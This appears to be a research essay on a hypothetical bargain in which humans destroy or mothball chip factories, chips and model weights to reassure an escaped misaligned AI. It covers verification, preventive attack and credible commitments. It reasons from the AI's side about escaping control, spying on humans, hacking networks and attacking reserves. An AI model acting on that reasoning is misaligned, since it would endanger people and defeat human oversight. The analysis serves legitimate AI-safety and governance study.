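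At least two companies have brought idle chip factories into use, but neither had stored one with a full set of tools. Intel built the shell of its Fab 42 factory in Arizona but left it unequipped in 2014. It decided in 2017 to finish the factory for $7 billion and began production in 2020. The Japanese firm Renesas closed a plant in Kofu in 2014 and reopened it in 2024, about two years after announcing that it would. It installed new equipment and intended the plant to make power chips, which are much simpler than AI chips. The existing building saved Intel little time, since equipping it took almost as long as TSMC needed for a whole factory. Humans who wanted a reserve would therefore have to store the tools, and an AI would have little reason to care about the buildings.

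Even a perfectly preserved factory would be slow to deliver chips, because an advanced chip spends about three months on the production line. So stored factories would add very little to *r*, the chance of a retaliatory restart, in the first weeks of a war. They would matter more in a conflict that lasted years, or to an AI worried about what humans might do over a decade of peace.

### A fighter jet and a nuclear reactor

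When the United States was about to end production of the F-22 fighter in 2009, the Air Force asked the research organisation RAND to compare ways of shutting down the production line. The Air Force later stored the main production tools at an army depot in California in case it needed spare parts. Congress then asked what a restart would take. According to TWZ's *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018), about 95% of the tooling was still available, but the Air Force estimated start-up costs of $9.9 billion over five years, excluding the aircraft themselves.

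| Part of the F-22 restart | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Refurbishing the production tools | $0.23 billion |
| Requalifying suppliers of parts and materials | $1.22 billion |
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.77 billion |
| Other restart costs | $1.16 billion |
| Additional government costs | $1.50 billion |

The tools account for only about 2% of the total. Redesign accounts for 58%, mainly because nobody was making the aircraft's radar or engine any more. The factory halls were either gone or in use for other aircraft, including the newer F-35. The National Interest's *A New Report Reveals Why There Won't Be Any 'New' F-22 Raptors* (2018) reports that the first new F-22s would not have flown until the mid to late 2020s.

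These figures may be too high. TWZ suspected that the Air Force had reached its conclusion in advance because it feared new F-22s would take money from the F-35. The last 60 F-22s had cost an average of $137 million each, but the Air Force expected new ones to cost more than $200 million. A government that wanted to convince an AI that its factories were harmless would also be tempted to exaggerate the restart time.

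A chip factory also depends on many outside suppliers, and under the bargain they might all be idle at once. The F-22 line, by contrast, was dormant while the rest of the aircraft industry kept working. If humans mothballed a chip factory but let its suppliers close, they could find fifteen years later that replacing the suppliers would cost more than replacing the factory.

The F-22 production line never reopened, but Holtec, which owns the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, has spent more than three years trying to restart it. The plant closed in May 2022 after more than 40 years of operation, according to *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Holtec had planned to dismantle it but told the NRC in early 2023 that it wanted to run the plant again. No American nuclear plant has ever gone from decommissioning back to producing power.

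Holtec first aimed to generate electricity at Palisades by the end of 2025. By October 2026 it would no longer give a date, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026), although it has a contract to sell power from March 2027. Inspectors had found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. Opponents of the restart blamed Holtec for failing to protect the generators when the plant shut, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026, and one fuel assembly soon tipped 30 degrees. Holtec had to design a special canister to remove it, and investigators still don't know why it tipped.

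The plant also had to find people who could run it. The National's *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (2026) quotes Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises a group critical of the restart, as saying that nine of 15 licensed operators failed their exam and that Holtec had no experience of operating reactors. Gundersen is not neutral, but a mothballed chip factory would also have to find qualified people if its old staff had retired.

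Restarting stored capacity could probably be easier than it has been at Palisades, whose owners closed it for good and didn't preserve it for a restart. Regulators also hold a reactor to standards that humans fighting for survival would ignore in a chip factory. But Palisades had advantages too, since it had been idle for less than a year when Holtec decided to restart it, and the rest of the nuclear industry was still working. Even with the delays, a restart in 2027 would be quicker than building a new reactor. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build.

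Storing chip factories could save less time. If ASML and the other toolmakers were still in business, humans might build a new factory in three or four years, and restarting an old one might save only a year or two. If the toolmakers were gone, restarting would save a decade or more. So if humans scrapped the toolmakers but mothballed a few complete factories, they would have a small reserve that was very hard to replace, and the AI would know which buildings to attack.

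### Chips in a warehouse

AI chips survive storage much better than factories do. Silicon barely ages when switched off, and sealed bags and dry air can protect it in a warehouse. The surrounding capacitors, fans, batteries and cooling-system seals are more likely to fail, so humans could store spare parts or test a sample of machines each year.

The restart time would depend on whether the chips sat in crates or in a finished data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI says that in 2024 it turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. It had money, contractors and a working electricity grid, and nobody was attacking it. Chips that were wired up and connected to power might run again within days, but they would be easier for the AI to find and seize.

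After the restart, humans would still have to train a rival. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million, on somewhat weaker chips, for DeepSeek-V3. If training ran equally efficiently on a reserve of 20,000 similar chips, the first would take about 64 days and the second about six. Both figures leave out the failed attempts and experiments that come before a final run. These models date from 2024, and a rival able to threaten a misaligned AI would need far more computing than either.

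The same arithmetic shows why destruction would be incomplete. A group that hid 1,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek's final run in about four months. If the world had 10 million AI chips and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the remaining 10,000 would be enough to repeat Meta's run, also in about four months. Shredding permanently destroys a chip and is easy to do, but finding every chip would be hard. Many home computers also contain graphics chips that can run and train small models.

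Without working factories, humans would have to rebuild one and run it for a few months to replace shredded chips, which could take anywhere from four years to more than ten. Stored chips could be usable within weeks or months. Storage and destruction therefore differ more for chips than for any other part of the capacity.

### Model weights

Storing model weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Drives wear out, but copying the file to a new one every few years can preserve it exactly and indefinitely. Once suitable chips are running, loading the file takes minutes or hours.

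Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and could delete them. Open-weight models like Kimi K3 would be harder to delete because thousands of people may have copies. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Deleting every closed model at that time would therefore have set humans back only a few months.

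The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had grown slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers may have run the open models through services that degraded their performance. Even so, people use open models for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

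But a model four months behind the best public one could be much further behind the misaligned AI. An AI that had escaped and couldn't be removed might be far ahead of anything its developer had released, and it might have kept improving since. A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 couldn't compete with such an AI, but it would still count as residual capacity because it could help humans write training software, design experiments and recover lost skills.

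Deleting closed weights would thus help the AI little, even if it could confirm that humans had kept no copies. Deletion would help more if it happened before anyone stole or published the weights, because the most advanced closed models would be the best starting point for a rival. Storing the weights on disconnected drives would require little of humans, but it would be a poor costly signal because insincere humans would lose nothing by doing it.

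### Whether people forget

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenge the common belief that weapons cannot be uninvented. They argue that designing nuclear bombs takes both explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which they can learn only through practice or from someone who already has it. They conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important though "qualified" sense, and anyone who wanted them would have to redo some of the inventing.

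The American trouble with Fogbank supports them. Nobody could remake this warhead material when officials wanted it in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the recovery. Workers had dismantled the original plant except for a small pilot line. The government built a new plant but opened it about a year late, which halved the time it had set aside for relearning the process. It also stopped work on the pilot line in 2003 because it needed the money elsewhere. When the final batches turned out faulty in March 2007, an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to meet that year's deadline.

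TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* uses an account from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, to explain what had gone wrong. Engineers had reconstructed the process from old records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original, and the warheads needed the impurity. The records evidently didn't mention this, perhaps because the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered.

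The delay and repairs cost $69 million, according to GAO. Of this, $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year, partly to preserve its technicians' skills. This is one of the few actual figures for the cost of preserving workers' skills, though it comes from a single case.

Fogbank also shows that a lost process can be recovered, since the government did so within eight years. The agency responsible said that the new material was at least as good as the old, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put online. Better records would have helped. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant, which made thousands of plutonium cores for bombs before it closed, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its scientists still use those records decades later.

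Some weapons knowledge is easy to recover even without records or experience. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to design a bomb using only public information. They succeeded, but they didn't have to manufacture anything, which is where the Fogbank engineers ran into trouble.

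Knowledge of how to train AI would probably fade more slowly than nuclear weapons skills. Researchers have published many thousands of papers along with working code, which anyone can copy. A student can practise on one graphics chip, while bomb designers have no comparable way to practise. Open-weight models also preserve some of the knowledge, since they can explain the methods and write much of the code.

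Large training runs depend more on experience. During 54 days of training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's engineers dealt with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly caused by faulty hardware. The leading companies also keep their best methods secret, so those methods would be lost if the staff dispersed and destroyed their notes. Humans who had lost all this might spend a year or two repeating earlier mistakes, but they would be unlikely to need a generation to recover.

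Chipmaking knowledge is closer to Fogbank. For years, Intel has required its factories to copy one another in every detail that might affect the product, a policy it calls "Copy Exactly!", because engineers can't always tell in advance which details matter. An AI that wanted humans to lose AI-building capacity for good would therefore do better to stop them practising chipmaking than to stop them reading about AI. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that lasting nuclear disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs, as well as the hardware.

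A mothballed factory would lose its value in the same way unless its engineers kept practising, even if their drills risked the false alarms that Ford feared.

### Why leftover capacity becomes more powerful

Any capacity that survives destruction may become more useful every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress, and its speed is very uncertain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by about a factor of 3 each year.

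*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. After allowing for other evidence, the post predicts a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized parts of the argument but agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low.

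Suppose training a dangerous rival today takes 100,000 chips for three months. The table shows how many chips the same job would need in five years at different rates.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Total fall over five years | Chips needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100,000 |
| Factor of 1.9 | About 25 | About 4,000 |
| Factor of 3 | 243 | About 410 |
| Factor of 20 | 3.2 million | Less than one |

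The last row is hard to believe, and the MIRI post doesn't claim it. The post's estimate covers one year and measures how quickly the cost of reaching a level falls once another developer has reached it. At a factor of 3, though, a hidden stock of 410 chips that was harmless on the day of the bargain would become dangerous within five years.

Progress would very likely slow under a ban. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with few chips to become more efficient: inventing better methods itself, copying innovations from the leading companies, and training on text that the leaders' models produce. The last two require a leader to follow, and after the bargain no human laboratory would be in front. The misaligned AI would still be ahead, though, and if it traded with people or advised them, they might try to train their own models on what it wrote.

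A shortage of chips would slow progress too. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the individual innovations it tested gave small gains, which were the same at every scale and added up to less than a factor of 10. The larger gains came from innovations that help more as computing grows, so people limited to a few hidden chips would miss most of the benefit. DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of Meta's chip-hours, but its most important innovations also worked best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's comparison of the two.

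Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that with a small, fixed amount of computing, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, roughly half the usual speed. This is the factor of 1.9 in the table. Nearly all of that gain came from a single invention, the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without another breakthrough of that size, progress on a small, fixed stock of chips could be far slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the standard estimates of training efficiency are misleading even in normal times.

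Automated AI research is one serious reason to expect faster progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers. If each software improvement helped these systems find the next, they might become extremely powerful without any new chips. This would require starting with a model that capable and enough chips to run many copies of it. If the reserve contained both, a restart could be much more dangerous than the reserve's size suggested.

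For people working in secret with a few thousand chips, software progress well below a factor of 3 a year seems most likely. Even at a factor of 1.5 a year, 1,000 hidden chips could do as much work after five years as about 7,600 could at the start. An AI that agreed to let humans keep some computers for hospitals and weather forecasts would therefore have reason to seek a limit that falls over time. Software progress also makes a mothballed reserve more capable, but the benefit to humans is reduced because the misaligned AI would be improving its own software with many more chips.

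### When the AI needs the factories

The AI runs on chips, which wear out. If 5% of working chips failed each year and nobody made replacements, about 60% would still work after ten years and 36% after twenty. Destroying the world's chip factories could therefore harm the AI as well as reassure it, so it might not want humans to destroy them.

How much a misaligned AI would mind losing this capacity depends on how soon it could build its own factories. That would take mines, chemical plants, precision workshops and robots that could do technicians' work, and for a while it might have none of these. An AI that planned to grow would mind even more than one that only wanted to survive, because without new chips it would have to rely on better software to grow.

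Instead of demolishing the factories, humans could hand them over to the AI. The AI would gain a supply of chips and would no longer have to worry about humans using those factories to build a rival. The commitment would be about as strong as demolition for as long as the AI could hold the sites. But unlike demolition, a handover would let the AI add chips every year and train better successors. Humans would lose the factories and strengthen the party they feared, which is the kind of concession Fearon's model of captured land describes.

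A factory handed over to the AI might not run without people. An advanced factory needs thousands of skilled staff and a steady supply of chemicals, gases and spare parts from many countries. Human workers who kept it running for the AI could stop if the AI broke the bargain. This would give humans some leverage that didn't depend on building a rival, and it would threaten the AI less than a warehouse full of chips. The leverage would last only until machines could replace the workers. Humans would also have to make sure that none of the new chips reached a secret laboratory.

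Some strategists have proposed that Taiwan should threaten to wreck its own chip factories if China invades, so that China would gain nothing by seizing them. Humans could make the same threat to an AI that depended on the factories. They would keep the factories running, share the output and install explosives or remote switches in the lithography machines. If the AI attacked, it would lose its future supply of chips within minutes, whereas building a rival would take humans months. The threat would be fairly believable, because carrying it out would hurt humans much less than releasing a second misaligned AI. It would fail against an AI that had stockpiled chips or could disarm the explosives first.

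Destroying the factories immediately would eliminate this threat, and mothballing them would weaken it, since the AI would already have adapted to going without their output. The best use of the factories may therefore differ from the best use of the chips. The table gives rough estimates for each part of the capacity, assuming careful storage and no attack during the restart.

| Part of the capacity | Decay in storage | Restart time | Rebuild time | Can destruction be complete? |
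|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and lithography tools | Fast without a crew; with one, mainly loss of suppliers | One to three years after long storage, plus about three months for the first chips | Three to five years if toolmakers survive; perhaps ten or more if they don't | Nearly, for EUV machines; much harder for the many older factories |
| Existing AI chips | Slow; boards and cooling parts fail first | Days if installed; about four months from crates | Factory rebuild time plus a few months | No, some would stay hidden |
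| Closed model weights | Almost none if custodians renew the copies | Hours, once chips are running | Months of training, given chips and staff | Possibly, if nobody has leaked a copy |
| Open model weights | Almost none | Hours, once chips are running | Not needed, because copies survive | No |
| Skill in training AI | Slow, since papers, code and open models remain | Months | One or two years of relearning | No |
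| Skill in making chips | Serious within a generation of workers | A year or more | Most of a decade if the experts have died | Partly, through long disuse |

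## Whether the AI could verify destruction or storage

Scrapping a chip factory reassures the AI only if it can see that the factory is gone and has reason to trust what it sees. It would want to know whether humans had destroyed or sealed the capacity they declared, whether they had kept any undeclared capacity, and whether the evidence was genuine. Governments have long experience of looking for hidden weapons, but they have never had to convince an opponent whose makers routinely put it in made-up situations.

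### Factories, tools and chips

Some weapons are easy to count from a distance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why the great powers agreed to limit large warships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers.

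The AI could watch a chip factory's demolition by satellite and check every week that nobody was building on the site. Satellite images wouldn't show whether the lithography machines were still inside when the factory was demolished, so the AI would also need to watch workers cut up each machine and check its serial number against the maker's sales records. This is feasible for EUV machines, since one company has made all of them and there are only a few hundred.

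There are far too many AI chips to examine individually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that data-centre inspectors could examine only a random sample of chips or racks, which would also protect trade secrets. An AI could check a chip warehouse in the same way. Suppose humans claim that the warehouse holds 100,000 chips but have replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. An inspector who switches on 300 random chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If humans have replaced only 100, the chance falls to 26%.

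The AI needs to verify a chip's destruction only once, but it has to keep verifying storage, as inspectors did at Iran's storage hall and the IRA's dumps. If a storm knocked out the warehouse cameras for a week, the AI would have to recount the chips or remain unsure whether any had been removed.

### What a wiped drive proves

Model weights are much harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do. An AI trying to confirm that humans had deleted their model weights would have a similar problem, because deleting a file leaves no physical remains to inspect.

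Computer scientists have a partial solution called a proof of secure erasure. In its simplest form, a verifier sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room for anything else. The exact definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires that the device's memory match the verifier's data at some moment during the test, and that the data be as large as the device's writable memory. To check a 4-terabyte drive, the AI would send 4 terabytes of random numbers and ask for them back.

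A second device can defeat this test by holding the random data while the first one keeps the weights. Most software-based versions therefore assume that the device can't get outside help during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues showed in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) that it is enough to assume the device can communicate with its helper only slowly. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a protocol with a different weakness, which is that it saves computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

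The verifier also has to know how much memory a device contains. Flash drives have spare memory that their users can't reach, and old data can survive there. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but this takes too much time and money to be practical. If each 4-terabyte drive had 7% spare memory, ten of them could hold 2.8 terabytes of hidden data, enough for the weights of Kimi K3.

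Shredding the drive would be simpler than any of these protocols, but neither shredding nor a perfect proof of erasure would rule out an earlier copy. Sealing the weights in a vault has the same weakness, so the AI would gain little from either deletion or storage. It should assume that humans still have some weights, as they certainly would for open models, and focus on the chips.

### Looking for capacity that humans didn't declare

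*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also focuses on chips. It was presented at IASEAI'26, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent outside a monitored facility. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which they could demand at suspicious sites. They would also interview AI researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

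A misaligned AI could do some kinds of verification better than a government. It could read every invoice in the chip supply chain and look for inconsistencies in the shipments. It could talk to ten thousand researchers every week, though it might be no better than a person at telling which of them were lying. It could also break into computer networks to collect a lot of data without permission.

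Electricity data would be of limited use to the AI. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, and a factory could hide that in its normal consumption. Chips in a crate draw no power. The AI might therefore detect a secret training run after it had started, but it couldn't use electricity data to find the chips beforehand.

Measures that depend on people would be less useful to the AI. Scher and colleagues think inspectors need physical access to chips, because remote methods are immature and an owner could evade them, for instance by not updating a chip's software. Without robots, the AI would have to send human inspectors, who might lie to protect humanity. A technician who found hidden chips would probably be more willing to report them to a rival government than to a misaligned AI. The AI could pay informers, and a few people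 might come forward because they feared the rival AI too.

Rivalry between governments might give the AI more help with verification. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each assume the other is hiding chips. If each feared what the other might build, each would have a reason to expose the other's cheating. The AI would lose this help if the two governments cheated together.

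The full version of the agreement (2025) lets the United States and China each run its own verification effort and requires the coalition's technical body to give them everything it collects, unfiltered. The AI should want the same right, because a human panel might leave out anything alarming. Challenge inspections would follow the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government requested one in that treaty's first 25 years, so the AI should probably make them routine rather than save them for a crisis, when a request would look like an accusation.

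Scher and colleagues considered a similar choice. They acknowledge that a country could break out of their agreement quickly if it kept its chips, but might need a decade or more if everyone had decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. An AI watching a stored reserve might have to notice a restart within weeks. If humans had destroyed everything they declared, the AI could miss the first year of rebuilding and still have time to object, although hidden chips would give it much less warning.

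### Suspicion and preventive war

A search that finds nothing lowers the AI's suspicion without removing it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that humans have a hidden laboratory, and that a year-long search would find the laboratory 80% of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the AI should lower its estimate to about 8%. If the search would find an existing laboratory only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 18%.

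In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain how suspicion like this can cause a war. In their model, a state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its opponent can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If the opponent can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new weapons as a fait accompli. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

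In the earlier model, the contented AI attacks if *q* (the chance of an unprovoked restart) exceeds *r* (the chance of a retaliatory one) by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a hidden laboratory would succeed half the time, and an attack would certainly stop it. If the AI sees a 30% chance that such a laboratory exists, *q* is 15% and *r* is zero, so it attacks even though there is probably no laboratory. After the more thorough search, *q* is about 4%, so the AI keeps the bargain.

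An AI that attacked because it suspected a hidden laboratory wouldn't know where the laboratory was, so it would have to attack things any laboratory would need, such as the electricity grid or researchers. An attack based on a false suspicion could therefore kill far more people than a raid on a known warehouse. But if the AI doubted that even a broad attack would stop a hidden laboratory, *r* would be higher and the AI would have less reason to attack.

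The case for storage is stronger if the AI could see a restart immediately and stop it. Humans would then have little reason to attempt one, so the AI might worry less about a well-watched reserve than about a possible hidden one. Destroying the declared reserve wouldn't remove the worry about a hidden one, but it could make cheating easier to spot, because nobody would have an innocent reason to order parts for a lithography machine.

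Scholars disagree about whether inspectors can ever prove that a hidden programme doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors couldn't have proved this in Iraq before the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, watching every possible facility continuously, would have satisfied the United States at a small fraction of the war's cost. They point out that American investigators managed such a search after the invasion, despite an insurgency. But those investigators searched one conquered country, while the AI would have to search the whole world for chips that might fit in a single room.

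### Inspection and the risk of attack

Iraq refused the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the refusal to Saddam Hussein's fear that the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, where he slept and might have hidden weapons, and to question the office responsible for both concealing weapons and guarding him. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide.

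Coe and Vaynman derive two conditions for an arms control deal from a formal model of bargaining, which they test against Iraq and other cases. Inspections have to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but they can't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always find such a level, however tempting it was to cheat.

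These conditions conflict severely for a mothballed reserve. To verify storage, the AI needs to know where the chips are, how many there are and whether anyone has connected the power, and it would need the same information to bomb them. More inspection lowers *q*, because the AI is more likely to catch a secret restart, but it also lowers *r*, because less of the reserve would survive an attack.

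Suppose there is a 40% chance that humans attempt a secret restart, which succeeds unless the AI catches it. Suppose also that if the reserve survives an attack, humans have a 50% chance of using it successfully. The grasping AI in the earlier model then keeps the bargain only if *r* exceeds *q* by at least 30 percentage points.

| Arrangement | AI catches a secret restart | Reserve survives an attack | *q* | *r* | Grasping AI |
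|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reserve, no inspection | 10% | 90% | 36% | 45% | Attacks |
| Limited inspection | 90% | 80% | 4% | 40% | Keeps the bargain |
| Unlimited inspection | 99% | 20% | 0.4% | 10% | Attacks |
| Destruction | Not needed | No reserve | 0 | 0 | Attacks |

Only limited inspection restrains the grasping AI, and even that would stop working if the reserve's chance of surviving fell below 68%. The contented AI keeps the bargain in every row, but it faces the least danger when humans have destroyed the reserve or opened it completely. The example assumes that humans attempt a restart equally often in every case, though they would probably try less often if they expected to get caught.

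Destruction avoids the conflict at declared sites, because humans have nothing left there for the AI to attack. The conflict remains elsewhere because, to look for hidden chips, the AI would want access to military bases, government computers and the electricity grid, all of which humans would need in a war. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even counting the chips in a data centre could expose its security systems. It adds that a rival who helps to develop a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. In this bargain, the AI would probably be better than humans at both hiding and finding backdoors.

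*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but that countries could still control the development of superintelligence with imperfect inspections. A country that let a human rival inspect its data centres would still have an army if the rival misused what it learned, but humans who let the AI inspect their only reserve might have no other defence.

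The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how inspections can be designed to check compliance while revealing little else. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors far less access. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Similarly, a sensor in a chip warehouse could report only whether anyone had opened a crate or switched on the power.

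The AI would still know where the warehouse was. In the late 1970s, the American government planned, but never built, a system to solve a similar problem. It would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters and opened the shelter roofs from time to time, so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles but not keep track of them. Humans could likewise move crates of chips among hundreds of vaults, let the AI open a random selection, and then shuffle the crates again. The AI would learn roughly how many chips there were but not where to strike, unless it could follow the trucks.

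### Whether the AI would believe its own eyes

Inspections can't help an AI that doubts what it sees. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden points out that humans control much of what AIs remember and perceive. Developers may also have good reasons to mislead AIs about dangerous subjects or about the safety measures around them. An AI that escaped would keep any false beliefs it had. For example, it might badly underestimate the number of chips in the world because somebody had trained it on the wrong figure.

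The AI might even doubt that it had escaped, since researchers sometimes give models fake opportunities to seize power. It could partly set this doubt aside, because if everything it perceives is fake, its decisions will have little effect on the real world, so it may as well act as though the world is real. But this reasoning doesn't help with a smaller deception, such as a fake video of a real warehouse.

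Finnveden suggests three policies that would make humans easier to believe:

- Companies would never deceive AIs about situations in which humans might want to make an honest deal with them.
- Companies would choose a particular piece of text, the "honesty string," and always tell an AI the truth when they included it in a message.
- Humans would compensate AIs that had harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them.

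In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) consider AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. They think the main obstacle to deals is that humans struggle to make believable promises. They propose a foundation whose trustees would hold money for an AI and represent its interests, because an AI can't sign a contract or go to court. They also advise humans to build a record of kept promises, and to pay immediately when an AI can prove right away that it has done its part. Humans could offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but an implausibly generous offer might increase those doubts.

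In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) proposes relying on people the AI already trusts. A company would sign ordinary contracts with several of them, promising them money if the AI behaved well. They would separately promise the AI that they would spend the money as it wished. A court could enforce the contracts, but the AI would have to take the personal promises on trust.

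Mikhail Samin commented that a company could fake the contracts along with the rest of the AI's surroundings. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and distinguished "tight" deployment, in which humans filter and edit what the AI sees, from "loose" deployment, in which it explores the internet freely. A company can easily fake an email to a tightly controlled AI, but faking the whole internet would be much harder. Another commenter, David Manheim, objected that loose deployment also makes an AI harder for humans to monitor.

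### Proposals that could work after an escape

Manheim's objection no longer matters much once an AI has escaped, because humans have already lost control of it. The AI could compare satellite images with shipping records, electricity prices and the phone traffic of people who used to work at a factory. Its copies could gather evidence separately and look for contradictions. To fake the demolition of a large factory, humans would have to keep all this evidence consistent for years. Hiding one room of chips would be easier, because the AI wouldn't know which evidence to check.

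The honesty string works only if a company can remove it from everyone else's messages, so it would fail with an escaped AI, whose incoming messages no company controls. A digital signature could replace it. Finnveden had doubts about signatures because he knew of no way for a language model to check one without software that humans might have tampered with, but an escaped AI could run its own software. A valid signature would still prove only that a government had sent the message, which could be a lie.

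Compensation has a different problem, because under the bargain humans would promise not to build the AI systems that could help settle payment later. Finnveden expects that humans will eventually have millions of aligned superintelligences to investigate which AIs deserve payment, and Stastny and colleagues expect better AI tools to settle some deals after the fact.

The foundation and the contracts are ways to pay an AI, and a court that can order a company to pay could do little to stop a government from restarting a chip factory. Trusted people could be more useful as witnesses, like the two clergymen who watched the IRA dispose of its weapons. The AI could choose engineers with a long record of honesty to watch the shredding. Nardo came to think that these schemes would get most of their credibility from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal mechanisms. But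 people who would never cheat over money might still lie to the AI if they thought it would save humanity.

Honesty about deals seems the most useful of the three policies after an escape. Humans would have to start early, though, because they couldn't create a record of honest dealing after losing control. An escaped AI could read about past experiments and see whether researchers had kept their promises to earlier models. Even a perfect record would have limits, since the companies that earned it couldn't make commitments for every government and laboratory.

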